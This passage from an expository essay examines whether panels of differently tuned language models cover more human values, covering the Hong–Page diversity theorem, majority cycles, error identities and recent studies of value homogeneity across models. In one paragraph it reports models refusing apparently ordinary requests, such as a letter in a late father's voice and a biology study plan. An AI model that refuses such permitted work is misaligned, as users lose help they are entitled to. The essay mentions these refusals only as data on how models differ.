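| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

Diversity here is the share of positions at which two agents' lists differ, averaged over all pairs in the group.

The best agents tend to be alike because, on any particular circle, certain step sizes happen to lead to high points, and the best-scoring agents have them. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation with groups of nine. On one circle, all nine of the best agents had steps 4 and 12, and together they used only five of the twelve step sizes. Nine random agents would use about eleven on average, since each step size has a 0.75⁹, or 7.5%, chance of appearing in none of their lists. So when one of the best agents gets stuck, most of the others are stuck too.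 Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, with more correlated errors among more accurate models, though the cause may be different.

### The theorem

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the logic of the simulation. It assumes that a single solution has the highest value and that no agent ever moves to a worse one. Running an agent again from where it stopped changes nothing. The other assumptions are:

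- Difficulty: no agent reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- Diversity: for every solution except the best one, at least one agent moves away from it.
- Uniqueness: exactly one agent has the highest average score.

Under these assumptions, with probability 1, there are numbers N₁ < N such that N₁ agents drawn at random do better as a group than the N₁ best agents from a separate random draw of N.

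The mathematician Abigail Thompson explains the proof by rolling a die to pick agents of six kinds (Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, 2014). Fifty rolls will almost certainly turn up all six kinds, and by the diversity assumption, all six together get stuck only at the best solution. Ten thousand rolls will turn up the best kind of agent far more than fifty times, so the best fifty agents are all copies of it. Fifty copies perform no better than one, and by the difficulty assumption, a single agent sometimes fails, so the first group wins. Hong and Page say that the exact copies appear only because this version of the theorem has a finite number of solutions, and that in a more general version the best agents are similar but not identical.

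### Thompson's objections and the replies

Thompson's first objection is that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it, because an agent can satisfy the diversity assumption by moving between two equally good solutions. In her counterexample, four solutions have values 1, 2, 2 and 3, and no agent that reaches either of the middle two can get from there to the top. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replied that a tie-breaking rule solves the problem, but as Romaniega points out, choosing between the two middle solutions still doesn't take anyone to the top. The mistake is easy to repair, because the theorem does hold if no two solutions have the same value, or if some agent can always make a strict improvement.

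Thompson's more serious objection is that the repaired theorem is trivial, since it shows only that a group containing every kind of agent, including the best, outperforms copies of one imperfect agent. This seems right, so the theorem can't answer the question Hong and Page use to introduce it, which is whether a firm choosing from 1,000 applicants should hire the 20 with the highest scores or 20 at random. The theorem doesn't cover groups of a given size, and its high-ability group contains only one kind of agent. Thompson adds that ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, whereas ten people would divide up the work. The assumption about copies is less strange for language models, because a developer can copy a model exactly. But two copies may still give different answers if their output is partly random, and a program can assign them different parts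 of a task.

The theorem doesn't explain the simulation either. In the version with steps of up to 20, every agent gets stuck at the second-highest point on the circle unless the highest point lies within the next 20 places. The highest point is that close on only about 1% of circles (20 in 1,999), so the diversity assumption fails on about 99% of them. The simulation is separate evidence, and Grim and colleagues treat it as the core of the paper.

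Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. When she built groups with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Kuehn called her mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" but found considerable value in her discussion of randomness. Singer's *Diversity, not randomness, trumps ability* (2019) disputed her explanation based on randomness as well, showing that groups that are diverse by some other measures do beat random ones.

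The problem is that the diversity measure compares lists position by position, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different even though they contain the same three steps. Grim, Singer and their colleagues built groups with as many different step sizes as possible, and these did significantly better than random groups. Variety in the available steps therefore explains the result better than randomness does. The same caution applies to choosing language models for a panel, because two models can differ in many measurable ways without either finding anything the other misses.

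### When the best performers win

On Hong and Page's circles, the value of one point is unrelated to the value of the next, so an agent that does well on one circle has no particular advantage on another. Grim and colleagues found that over 100 circles, every step size appeared about equally often among the best agents. They argue that these agents are lucky rather than expert, because an expert should also do well on new problems of the same kind.

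To model expertise, they made the circles smoother by assigning random values only to some points, spaced x places apart on average, and joining them with straight lines. On the original circles, nine random agents had scored 94.8 against 92.5 for the nine best, and had won on 97.6% of 1,000 circles. Once the smoothing factor x rose above 4, the best agents won narrowly. At a factor of 6, the best agents scored 0.760 and the random ones 0.756, now on a scale from 0 to 1.

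On the smoother circles, skill also carried over from one circle to another. At a smoothing factor of 10, nearly all of the best agents had steps of 1 and 12 in their lists. A step of 1 lets an agent climb the slope it is on, and a step of 12 gives it the best chance of jumping over a valley.

Other changes to the set-up favour the random group again. With a smoothing factor of 8, random agents win if step sizes go up to 24 instead of 12. They also benefit if all members search simultaneously and continue from the best point that any of them found, although Hong and Page had reported that it made no difference whether agents searched in turn or together. Increasing the group size favours random agents over the best ones, and in many settings a mixture of the two did better than either.

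*Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* (2023) likewise ties the advantage of random groups to rugged problems with many possible search rules. Romaniega proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion, that ability trumps diversity. In this theorem, the high-ability group never makes a solution worse. One member of the diverse group does so at a single point, and the group can stop there if two members keep undoing each other's moves. Romaniega claims only that the choice of assumptions determines which group does better, not that the theorem has any social content. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated and analysed Hong and Page's models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*. They conclude that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when.

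We can therefore safely conclude only that the best group need not consist of the best individuals, and even that depends on having plenty of candidates. Page notes that in a pool of only 15 problem solvers, the best ten should beat a random ten, because the best ten from such a small pool are bound to be diverse. Choosing a panel from a dozen leading language models is closer to this case than to the simulation.

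### Searching differently and wanting different things

Both sides of this dispute assume that the agents share a value function and differ only in how they search. If one agent finds a better solution, it is better by every agent's standard, and the next agent can build on it. Differently aligned models have different value functions, so a change that improves an answer by one model's standard may make it worse by another's.

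Page separates the two kinds of difference in his book *The Difference* (2007). People with the same fundamental preferences, or values, may disagree about how to satisfy them because they have different beliefs about how the world works. This disagreement can be useful, whereas differences in fundamental preferences make it harder for a group to choose.

Romaniega raises the same issue for political uses of the theorem. In Romaniega's reading of the philosopher John Rawls, reasonable people may value most outcomes differently and still agree on which one is best. Another philosopher, Gerald Gaus, thinks even that much agreement is too much to expect. Hong and Page's assumption that agents agree on the value of every solution fails in both cases.

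Without a shared value function, the procedure itself can fail. The group is supposed to stop when no member can find an improvement. But if two models have different favourites and each can always find its own, each will replace the other's choice on its turn, and the search will never end.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

A vote would at least bring the search to an end, but it may not produce a stable choice. Suppose someone asks how to care for an elderly parent who can no longer manage alone. The parent could move in with the family, stay at home with a visiting carer or go to a care home. Three models, each tuned to put a different value first, rank the options like this:

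| Value put first | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: family duty | Move in | Visiting carer | Care home |
| Model 2: the adult child's freedom | Visiting carer | Care home | Move in |
| Model 3: the parent's safety | Care home | Move in | Visiting carer |

Model 3 puts the visiting carer last because the parent would be alone at night. Each ranking makes sense on its own. But models 1 and 3 rank moving in above a visiting carer, models 1 and 2 rank a visiting carer above a care home, and models 2 and 3 rank a care home above moving in. Every option loses to another by two votes to one. This is a majority cycle, which Condorcet described in 1785 in the same work as his jury theorem.

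If the models vote on two of the options first and then compare the winner with the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides the outcome. Agents that share a value function and judge it correctly can't produce a cycle, because they all rank the options in the same order.

When three models each rank three options, only 12 of the 216 (6³) possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%, produce a cycle. Cycles can't occur if the options lie along a line, such as from low to high spending, and each model ranks options lower the further they are from its preferred point on either side.

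Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options and at least two voters, no rule can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

- If every voter ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
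- No single voter's ranking always prevails.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. A rule can avoid this limit by also using how strongly each model favours an option, as weighted mixtures do, but someone then has to decide how to compare those strengths between models. The theorem also assumes that the group needs a ranking, which isn't necessary if the answer sets out all three options for the parent's care with the reasons for each.

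### Averaging estimates and averaging wishes

Page also defends diversity in prediction, where a group estimates a number. The slides for his talk *Diversity Bonuses* (Page 2016) summarise the argument as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity". This is an exact identity and takes only a few lines to derive. Let the guesses be s₁ to sₙ, their average c and the true value θ. Each guess misses the truth by

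sᵢ − θ = (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ)

Squaring both sides gives

(sᵢ − θ)² = (sᵢ − c)² + 2(sᵢ − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)²

Now average over all the guesses. The middle term disappears, because the differences between the guesses and their own average add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

The squared error of the average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance. Suppose three models guess 40, 55 and 70 and the truth is 50. Their average is 55, which has a squared error of 25. The individual squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175, and the variance is (225 + 0 + 225)/3 = 150. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives 175 − 150 = 25, the squared error of the average guess.

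Since a variance can't be negative, the squared error of the average guess is never larger than the average squared error of the individual guesses. But the average guess isn't always better than the best individual guess. Here it is exactly as good as the best guess, 55. If the truth were 40, the average would be off by 15, while the first model would be exactly right.

More diversity doesn't guarantee a smaller error either. Romaniega stresses that the two terms on the right depend on the same guesses, so changing one usually changes the other. If the guess of 70 becomes 85, the variance rises from 150 to 350 and the squared error of the average rises from 25 to 100. If the guess of 40 becomes 25 instead, the variance also rises to 350, but the squared error falls to 0 because the average is now 50, the correct value. Diversity helps when it makes errors cancel out, and the variance doesn't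 measure whether they do.

All of this depends on there being one true value. Suppose instead that the three numbers are recommendations for how many minutes a day a child should spend on screens, and that parents fall into two groups, one wanting 30 minutes and the other 70. The average recommendation is still 55, which is 25 minutes more than the first group wants and 15 minutes less than the second group wants. If the models' recommendations stay separate, the closest one for the first group is 40, which is 10 minutes more than it wants, and the second group gets exactly the 70 it wants.

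| | Nearest miss, group wanting 30 | Nearest miss, group wanting 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Average only (55) | 25 | 15 |
| All three (40, 55, 70) | 10 | 0 |

The identity still holds for both groups. For the first group, the average squared miss is 775, and 775 − 150 = 625, or 25². For the second, it is 375, and 375 − 150 = 225, or 15². Averaging still beats a typical recommendation for each group. But a group of parents has no reason to care about the typical recommendation if one of the three suits it much better.

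If an answer within 10 minutes of what a group wants counts as representing that group, the average has an output coverage of 0, while the list of all three covers both groups. The list's validity is 2/3, because neither group wants anything close to 55. When a single number has to apply to everyone, as with a speed limit, a list doesn't settle the matter and some compromise is unavoidable. Any single number is at least 20 away from either 30 or 70. An answer to a question about values usually doesn't face this limit.

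### What carries over to values

Searching for solutions in different ways remains useful when values differ, because the options still have to be found. In the example of the elderly parent, a fourth model might suggest a small separate flat beside the family's house, with an alarm that calls them at night. If the other three models all rank this above their previous first choices, it wins every comparison and the cycle no longer matters. Steve Denning's summary of *The Difference* gives a similar example. Gwen and Tess have different goals, but if they also think differently, Gwen may find a solution that Tess improves, and both may prefer the result to what they had.

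The validity measure used for coverage would miss this benefit. The flat would count against the answer if nobody in the reference group had thought of it, even if most of them would welcome it. To find out whether a panel of models has produced a useful new option, a researcher would have to show it to people and ask.

Page also suggests that different values can lead to different ways of searching, because people acquire the mental tools that help them get what they want. Someone who cares most about safety learns to look for hazards, while someone who cares most about freedom learns to look for restrictions. Tuning might have a similar effect on language models, or it might give the models in a panel different values but leave them searching the same way, so that they consider the same options and only rank them differently.

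Hong and Page's framework, like voting, does suit the factual task of finding out what views people hold. Models with opposing values can all be asked to list the views on screen time among parents in a particular town, for example, and a more complete and accurate list is better whatever the models' own values are. Hong and Page observe that a person's worth to a group depends on how much they improve on what the others can do, and marginal coverage measures the same thing for lists of views. Applied here, their diversity assumption would mean that whenever a view is missing from the list, at least one model can supply it. Hong and Page could assume such a condition, but it has to be tested for a panel of language models.

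## How much the values of current models differ

Two models must express different values for one to supply a view that the other misses. Several recent studies find that leading models give much the same answers to questions about values, and that their answers vary less than people's do. Other studies find large differences between models. Most of these findings are compatible because the studies ask different kinds of questions and compare the models against different baselines.

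### Everyday requests

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 models with 15,000 people from nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers prepared 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations or help with a piece of writing. For each request they selected three answers: two that express opposite values and one that balances them. Each participant saw 20 of the requests and, for each one, chose their preferred answer from these three and a standard answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

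About 70% of the requests concern two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. For example, a traditional answer to someone struggling with a loss might be that faith can support them, while a secular one might be that healing takes time.

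A traditional or survival answer earns no points, a balanced one earns half a point, and a secular-rational or self-expression one earns a full point. Averaging the points for the answers a person chose gives that person's score on each dimension, from 0 to 1. In all five countries the scores centre on the balanced position, but a substantial share of people fall clearly into each of the four quadrants.

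The models answered the same requests, and GPT-4o judged which way each answer leaned compared with the balanced answer. In English, all 21 models scored almost exclusively in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that these scores match only 41% of human preference scores.

The 41% figure counts people who score at least as high as the lowest model score on each dimension. Suppose the lowest secular-rational score is 0.6, from model A, and the lowest self-expression score is 0.55, from model B. A person who scores 0.7 and 0.6 counts as matched, but someone who scores 0.3 and 0.8 doesn't, because every model is more secular than they are. The figure therefore describes the whole pool of 21 models, and no single model can match more people than that. The count is also generous, since it doesn't require any one model to be close to a person on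 both dimensions. The other 59% lie outside the models' range on at least one dimension, so no weighted average of the models' scores can match theirs.

The result covers only two broad dimensions, which the researchers chose as a minimum that any varied set of answers should cover. The judge was right on 80% to 91% of the answers with known labels, depending on the language and dimension. Random mistakes are unlikely to have put 21 models in the same quadrant, but a systematic bias in the judge could have. The human scores are also noisy. If half the requests test each dimension, each person's score on a dimension is based on about seven choices, so some of the variation among people is due to chance.

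In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models lean the same way as in English but less strongly, and in Hindi some of them shift towards traditional and survival values. A panel that drafted answers in several languages might therefore cover a wider range of values than one that drafted only in English.

The models can write traditional answers but rarely do so by default. Averaged across models, a set of four English answers sampled from one model included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Both figures rise considerably when the prompt asks for answers with diverse values.

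### Average profiles and single cases

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found even closer agreement between models. The researchers collected 3,000 dilemmas about work, money, education, relationships and ethics from advice forums on Reddit. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote possible actions for each dilemma, each expressing one of ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, benevolence or power. This produced 15,000 questions with four options each.

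The researchers calculated how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose each value. These profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models. Among 47 people in the United States, the correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

The models may still have given different answers, because a profile records how often a model chooses a value but not in which cases. Suppose two models face 100 choices between honesty and kindness. Model 1 chooses honesty in cases 1 to 60 and kindness in the rest. Model 2 chooses kindness in cases 1 to 40 and honesty in the rest. Their profiles are identical, since both choose honesty 60 times and kindness 40 times, but they agree only in cases 41 to 60.

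In the study's data, the average profile of the 47 people correlates at 0.99 with that of the models, even though the people differ widely from one another. The comparison exaggerates how much more people vary than models, because a model's profile usually rests on 15,000 questions and a person's on only about 107. For a value chosen 10% of the time, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points for the model and 2.9 points for the person. Two people with identical values would therefore have different profiles, although noise probably can't explain a correlation as low as −0.79.

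The models differed more on a standard questionnaire that asked each model to rate how well short descriptions of people matched it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings had an average correlation of 0.70 with those of the other models, while all pairs without Gemini correlated above 0.85.

A better test compares verdicts case by case. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) did this with 500 short moral cases, which asked, for instance, whether an action is wrong or whether an excuse for not doing a duty is reasonable. Three human annotators from a group of five judged each case, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. All of them also gave reasons, mostly chosen from a fixed list.

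| Average agreement between pairs | Human annotators | Three leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict | 0.881 | 0.912 |
| Principles that make an action wrong | 0.420 | 0.687 |
| Principles that bear on an excuse | 0.265 | 0.478 |
| Main reason an excuse succeeds or fails | 0.632 | 0.767 |
| Main reason an expectation is fair or unfair | 0.727 | 0.760 |

The two rows on principles show overlap, which is the number of principles that both members of a pair chose divided by the number that at least one chose. If one picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and justice, the overlap is 1/3.

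The models agree on verdicts only slightly more than the people do, but they agree much more on the principles behind those verdicts. An Overton-pluralistic answer should present different reasons as well as different conclusions. People who condemn the same action often do so for different reasons, and a panel of these three models would convey less of that variety. However, there were only five annotators, so the human figures may not hold for a wider population.

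Four smaller open models agreed with one another less than the leading models did on all four kinds of reason, even though all four are from Google's Gemma family. Some of their differences are probably mistakes. One of them matched the human majority on only about half of the cases about which of two options leads to more overall welfare, compared with about 90% for the leading models. Adding weaker models to a panel may therefore increase disagreement without adding views that people hold.

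Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, included cases that people disagree about. They repeatedly asked ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which of two people was morally better, describing each person only by two acts. They then used the Elo system from chess to turn each model's choices into ratings for 160 such people. The average correlation between two models' ratings was 0.939.

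In five of the comparisons, one person had done something extremely good and something slightly wrong, while the other had done two slightly good things. To invent an example, one person might have rescued a stranger from a fire but lied to a friend, while the other returned a lost wallet and helped a neighbour. The 25 human participants split on all five comparisons, with majorities of 56% to 72%. In each comparison, all ten models' ratings favoured the person most participants preferred. The human majority averaged 62%, and ten people picked at random from a population split that way would all agree only about 1% of the time.

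The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a rating combines many choices, a little like a majority vote within each model. A model that slightly preferred one person would rate that person higher every time, while a human participant with the same slight preference would sometimes choose the other. The ratings still show that all ten models lean the same way on questions where people disagree.

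Models also lean the same way when they give ordinary advice. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit, each with two options. All three models favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection in every forum studied. The researchers didn't ask people to choose between the same options, so it is unclear whether people would lean the other way.

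### Common values and rarer ones

Models rarely mention values outside their most common ones, and they differ from people more in this than in which values they mention most. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger et al., 2025) studied 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The dilemmas had an average of 32 human judgements each, most with a written justification, and the researchers asked models for the same number. A language model then identified the values in each justification, and the researchers grouped these into 60 categories.

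The ten most common of the sixty values made up 81.6% of mentions by models but only 35.2% of mentions by people. Nine of the ten were the same for both groups. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

Part of this contrast may come from writing style. Models often justify a judgement in general terms such as "autonomy", while people refer to details of the story, which a program may sort into many different categories. Even a value with 0.1% of the mentions appears in a large enough pool of answers, and a summary could include it. But a panel with only one answer per model would probably miss it.

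Russo and colleagues also compared a panel of models with single models. For each dilemma, they measured the gap between the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable and the share of model outputs that did. The gap averaged 0.25 for the best single models and 0.22 for a panel that drew its outputs from all ten models.

This panel beat its best member on a distributional measure, though not by much. If all the models had erred in the same direction on each dilemma, the panel's error would have equalled the average of its members' errors, which can't be smaller than the best member's. So on at least some dilemmas, some models must have found the behaviour acceptable too often and others too rarely, although part of this could be sampling noise.

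The panel did worst on dilemmas that split people about evenly, where its average error was about 0.30, compared with about 0.34 for the GPT models. For example, the error would be 0.30 if 80% of the panel's outputs called the behaviour acceptable while only half of the people did. On these evenly split dilemmas, even the best models often settled on one judgement, usually "acceptable".

Models also concentrated on common responses in the creative tasks that Yang and colleagues studied. Pooling their five open models brought diminishing gains and never matched the coverage of a single human sample. Averaged across model settings, one model covered 40% as much as a human sample of the same size on the rope task, 43% on the unrelated-words task and 53% on Harry Potter fan fiction. Larger models had no consistent advantage.

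The shortfall was greatest for unusual human responses. In the fan fiction, a model's output more often came close to passages with familiar characters and places, such as Hogwarts, than to passages that brought in characters from outside the series. If every model mostly produces common human responses, a second model will largely repeat the first, which would explain the diminishing gains. Although the tasks were creative rather than moral, the pattern resembles Russo and colleagues' finding that models concentrate on the values people mention most.

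### One dominant answer and a long tail

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim that models are too alike. The researchers gave models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers to each from every model, and measured how similar the answers were in a numerical representation of meaning. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In their most prominent example, a request for a metaphor about time, they described the answers from 25 models as forming two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They warn that an ensemble of models may not be truly diverse if its members share training and alignment methods.

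Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined these results and found the evidence weaker than it looked. The main problem is that Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.1, even though any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7. The lowest average similarity between two models in the original study was about the same, at 0.71.

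Some excess similarity remains. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model scored that high, even with a sampling method meant to increase diversity. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the answers to unrelated requests as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

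The re-analysis also corrects the example about time. The answers form one very dominant idea with a long tail of rare ones, rather than two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compares time to. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving, and there were 144 different comparisons. Of 750 answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5% used a river, and there were 37 different comparisons.

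Combining the models by vote would almost always return the river, while a pool that kept every answer would also contain the tail. The format of an answer may contribute as much variety as the choice of model. In the newer set, 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors at once, and most of those answers came from five of the 15 models, so the tail doesn't show that each model has its own ideas.

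Neither study shows that models are less varied than people on these requests. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might choose it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Evidence that models differ

Models can look very different when researchers search for cases that separate them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), including researchers from Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab, did this on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, they had language models write three requests in which the two values conflict. One request was fairly neutral, and in each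 of the other two the user clearly favoured one of the values.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to about 300,000 scenarios, and Claude Opus 4 scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios (73%), and most models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 (23%). The threshold for high disagreement was a standard deviation of 1.5, which twelve models would just reach if six scored 2 and six scored 5.

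Some values vary by developer. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth, and OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and professional excellence. On other values, such as business effectiveness, models differed by a factor of up to 4.5, with no clear division between companies.

These differences would only partly help a panel cover more human views. Some reflect a conflict of values that people have too. When asked about charging different prices in regions with different incomes, one OpenAI model emphasised social equity and another favoured leaving the matter to the market. Many other differences are about whether to help at all. Three Claude models declined when a user asked, on their late father's birthday, for a letter in his voice. Claude Opus 4 refused to write a study plan in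 synthetic biology because of a safety filter against biological weapons. Such a refusal differs sharply from a helpful answer, but it adds no viewpoint on the question.

The percentages also don't represent ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to force a choice, made two-thirds of them one-sided and favored cases with more disagreement when they removed near-duplicates. They had no human answers to compare with, so the study doesn't show how many of the models' positions people share.

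Differences between models from different countries are easier to connect with human disagreements. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked how positive or negative the writer seemed about the person. This avoids directly asking models for their political opinions, which tends to give inconsistent results.

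American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from Arab countries stood out most clearly from the rest and were relatively critical of figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Even American models differed significantly from one another on progressive values.

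The same model also gave different assessments in different languages. Bladon and a co-author (2026) likewise conclude in *It's the humans, not the data* that the language of the prompt amplifies geopolitical bias, which they trace to post-training.

The models that Buyl and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier. Their regional comparisons also subtract the average across regions, which makes differences easier to see but removes whatever all the models have in common. A panel of American and Chinese models would probably add political perspectives that a purely American one lacks, but it might add almost nothing on personal dilemmas, where Huang and colleagues found nearly identical average profiles for models from the two countries.

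### Where models disagree and where people do

Models can give similar answers to most questions and still disagree sharply on a few. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. All five gave the same yes-or-no verdict on 79 of them. On the other 21, agreement was close to chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

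That figure is low largely because Madur selected only the 21 scenarios where at least one model dissented. Five models form ten pairs, of which six agree if one model dissents and four agree if the models split three to two. Agreement on these scenarios therefore couldn't have exceeded six pairs out of ten. It averaged 5.4, so about 15 of the 21 scenarios had a single dissenter and about six had a three-to-two split.

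Madur also tested whether letting the models reason before answering would make them agree more. On the 21 disputed scenarios, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7. But alpha for all 100 scenarios barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.79, so the models must have begun to disagree on some scenarios where they had been unanimous. Most of the apparent improvement is probably regression to the mean, because scenarios selected for high disagreement tend to show less of it when tested again.

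The models described their ethical approaches somewhat differently. Gemini 3 Flash labelled about 59% of its answers utilitarian, or based on the overall consequences of actions. GPT-5.5 labelled 41% to 45% of its answers deontological, or based on duties and rules, which was the highest share of any model. But across all five models, these two labels accounted for at least three-quarters of the answers. The rest were labelled as care ethics, virtue ethics or other approaches.

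The choice of questions therefore explains much of the conflict between studies. Models will agree often on a benchmark with many uncontroversial cases and much less on one built from forced trade-offs. Results also depend on whether a study compares models with one another or with people. Suppose people's positions on some issue range from 0 to 1, and five models are at 0.6, 0.65, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Comparing the models with one another will show consistent differences, while comparing them with people will show that no model represents anyone below 0.6. Both findings are correct, but the second matters more for coverage.

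What a panel gains depends on whether its members disagree on the same questions as people do:

| | People largely agree | People disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Models agree | One model is usually enough | The pool misses views that people hold |
| Models disagree | The pool may add views that hardly anyone holds | The pool can cover more than its best member |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues found five comparisons on which people split but all ten models agreed, and these belong in the top right. Many of the Reddit dilemmas that divided people evenly also belong there, because models often settled on one judgement. Some OvertonBench questions probably belong in the bottom right, because the pool of eight models covered many more viewpoints than its best member did, even if part of that gain came from having eight attempts. Madur describes most of the 21 disputed scenarios as cases that moral philosophers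 already contest, so they would also belong in the bottom right. But nobody asked a sample of people about those scenarios, or about the 70,000 that divided the models in the stress test.

A high rate of disagreement between models is a poor basis for choosing a panel. Two models may disagree on a third of all questions because one refuses more requests or makes more mistakes. A pair that disagrees on only a twentieth could be more useful if people also disagree on those questions and each model expresses a view that many of them hold.

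## Shared pretraining and what later tuning can change

Models may agree on contested questions because they learned from much the same text, because developers later tuned them towards similar values, or because some of them learned from the others' answers. The cause matters to anyone building a panel of models. If the agreement comes from later tuning, tuning copies of one model to different values should remove it, but if it comes from pretraining, the copies may still agree about everything the tuning didn't cover.

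### A simple illustration

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model's score for an answer, meaning how strongly it favours that answer, has three parts:

score = pretraining part + tuning part + noise

Two models built on the same base model (one that has only been pretrained) share the pretraining part of their scores. Each has its own tuning part and its own noise, and all the parts are independent. If the variances of the pretraining, tuning and noise parts are 4, 1 and 1, the correlation between the two models' scores is 4/(4 + 1 + 1), or 0.67, because only the shared part makes the scores rise and fall together. On subjects that the tuning data never touched, the tuning part is zero and the correlation rises to 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. By the formula for effective votes, any number of models correlated at 0.67 are equivalent to at most 1.5 independent models, and at 0.80 to at most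 1.25.

By the same arithmetic, two answers sampled from one tuned model correlate at 5/6, or 0.83, because they differ only in noise. If tuning pushes two models in exactly opposite directions, their correlation is still (4 − 1)/6, or 0.5. Two independently tuned models from different developers also correlate at 0.5 if their pretraining parts share three of the four units of variance.

The conclusion depends on the invented numbers. If the tuning part had a variance of 16, the correlation on tuned subjects would be only 4/21, or 0.19. So the size of each part has to come from experiments.

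### New seeds and new base models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) compared pretraining and fine-tuning using reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting parameters and their sample of the pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

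On ordinary test data, the 25 models were about equally accurate. They differed more when they chose the best of 16 summaries of an online post. Pairs of the largest models picked the same summary 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% if they didn't, compared with 6% for random choices.

This extra variety made groups of reward models better at choosing summaries. When a single model picked the best of 64 summaries, its choice beat a summary written without selection on 85.3% of posts, according to a larger reward model. Picking by the average score of five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and using five models with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%.

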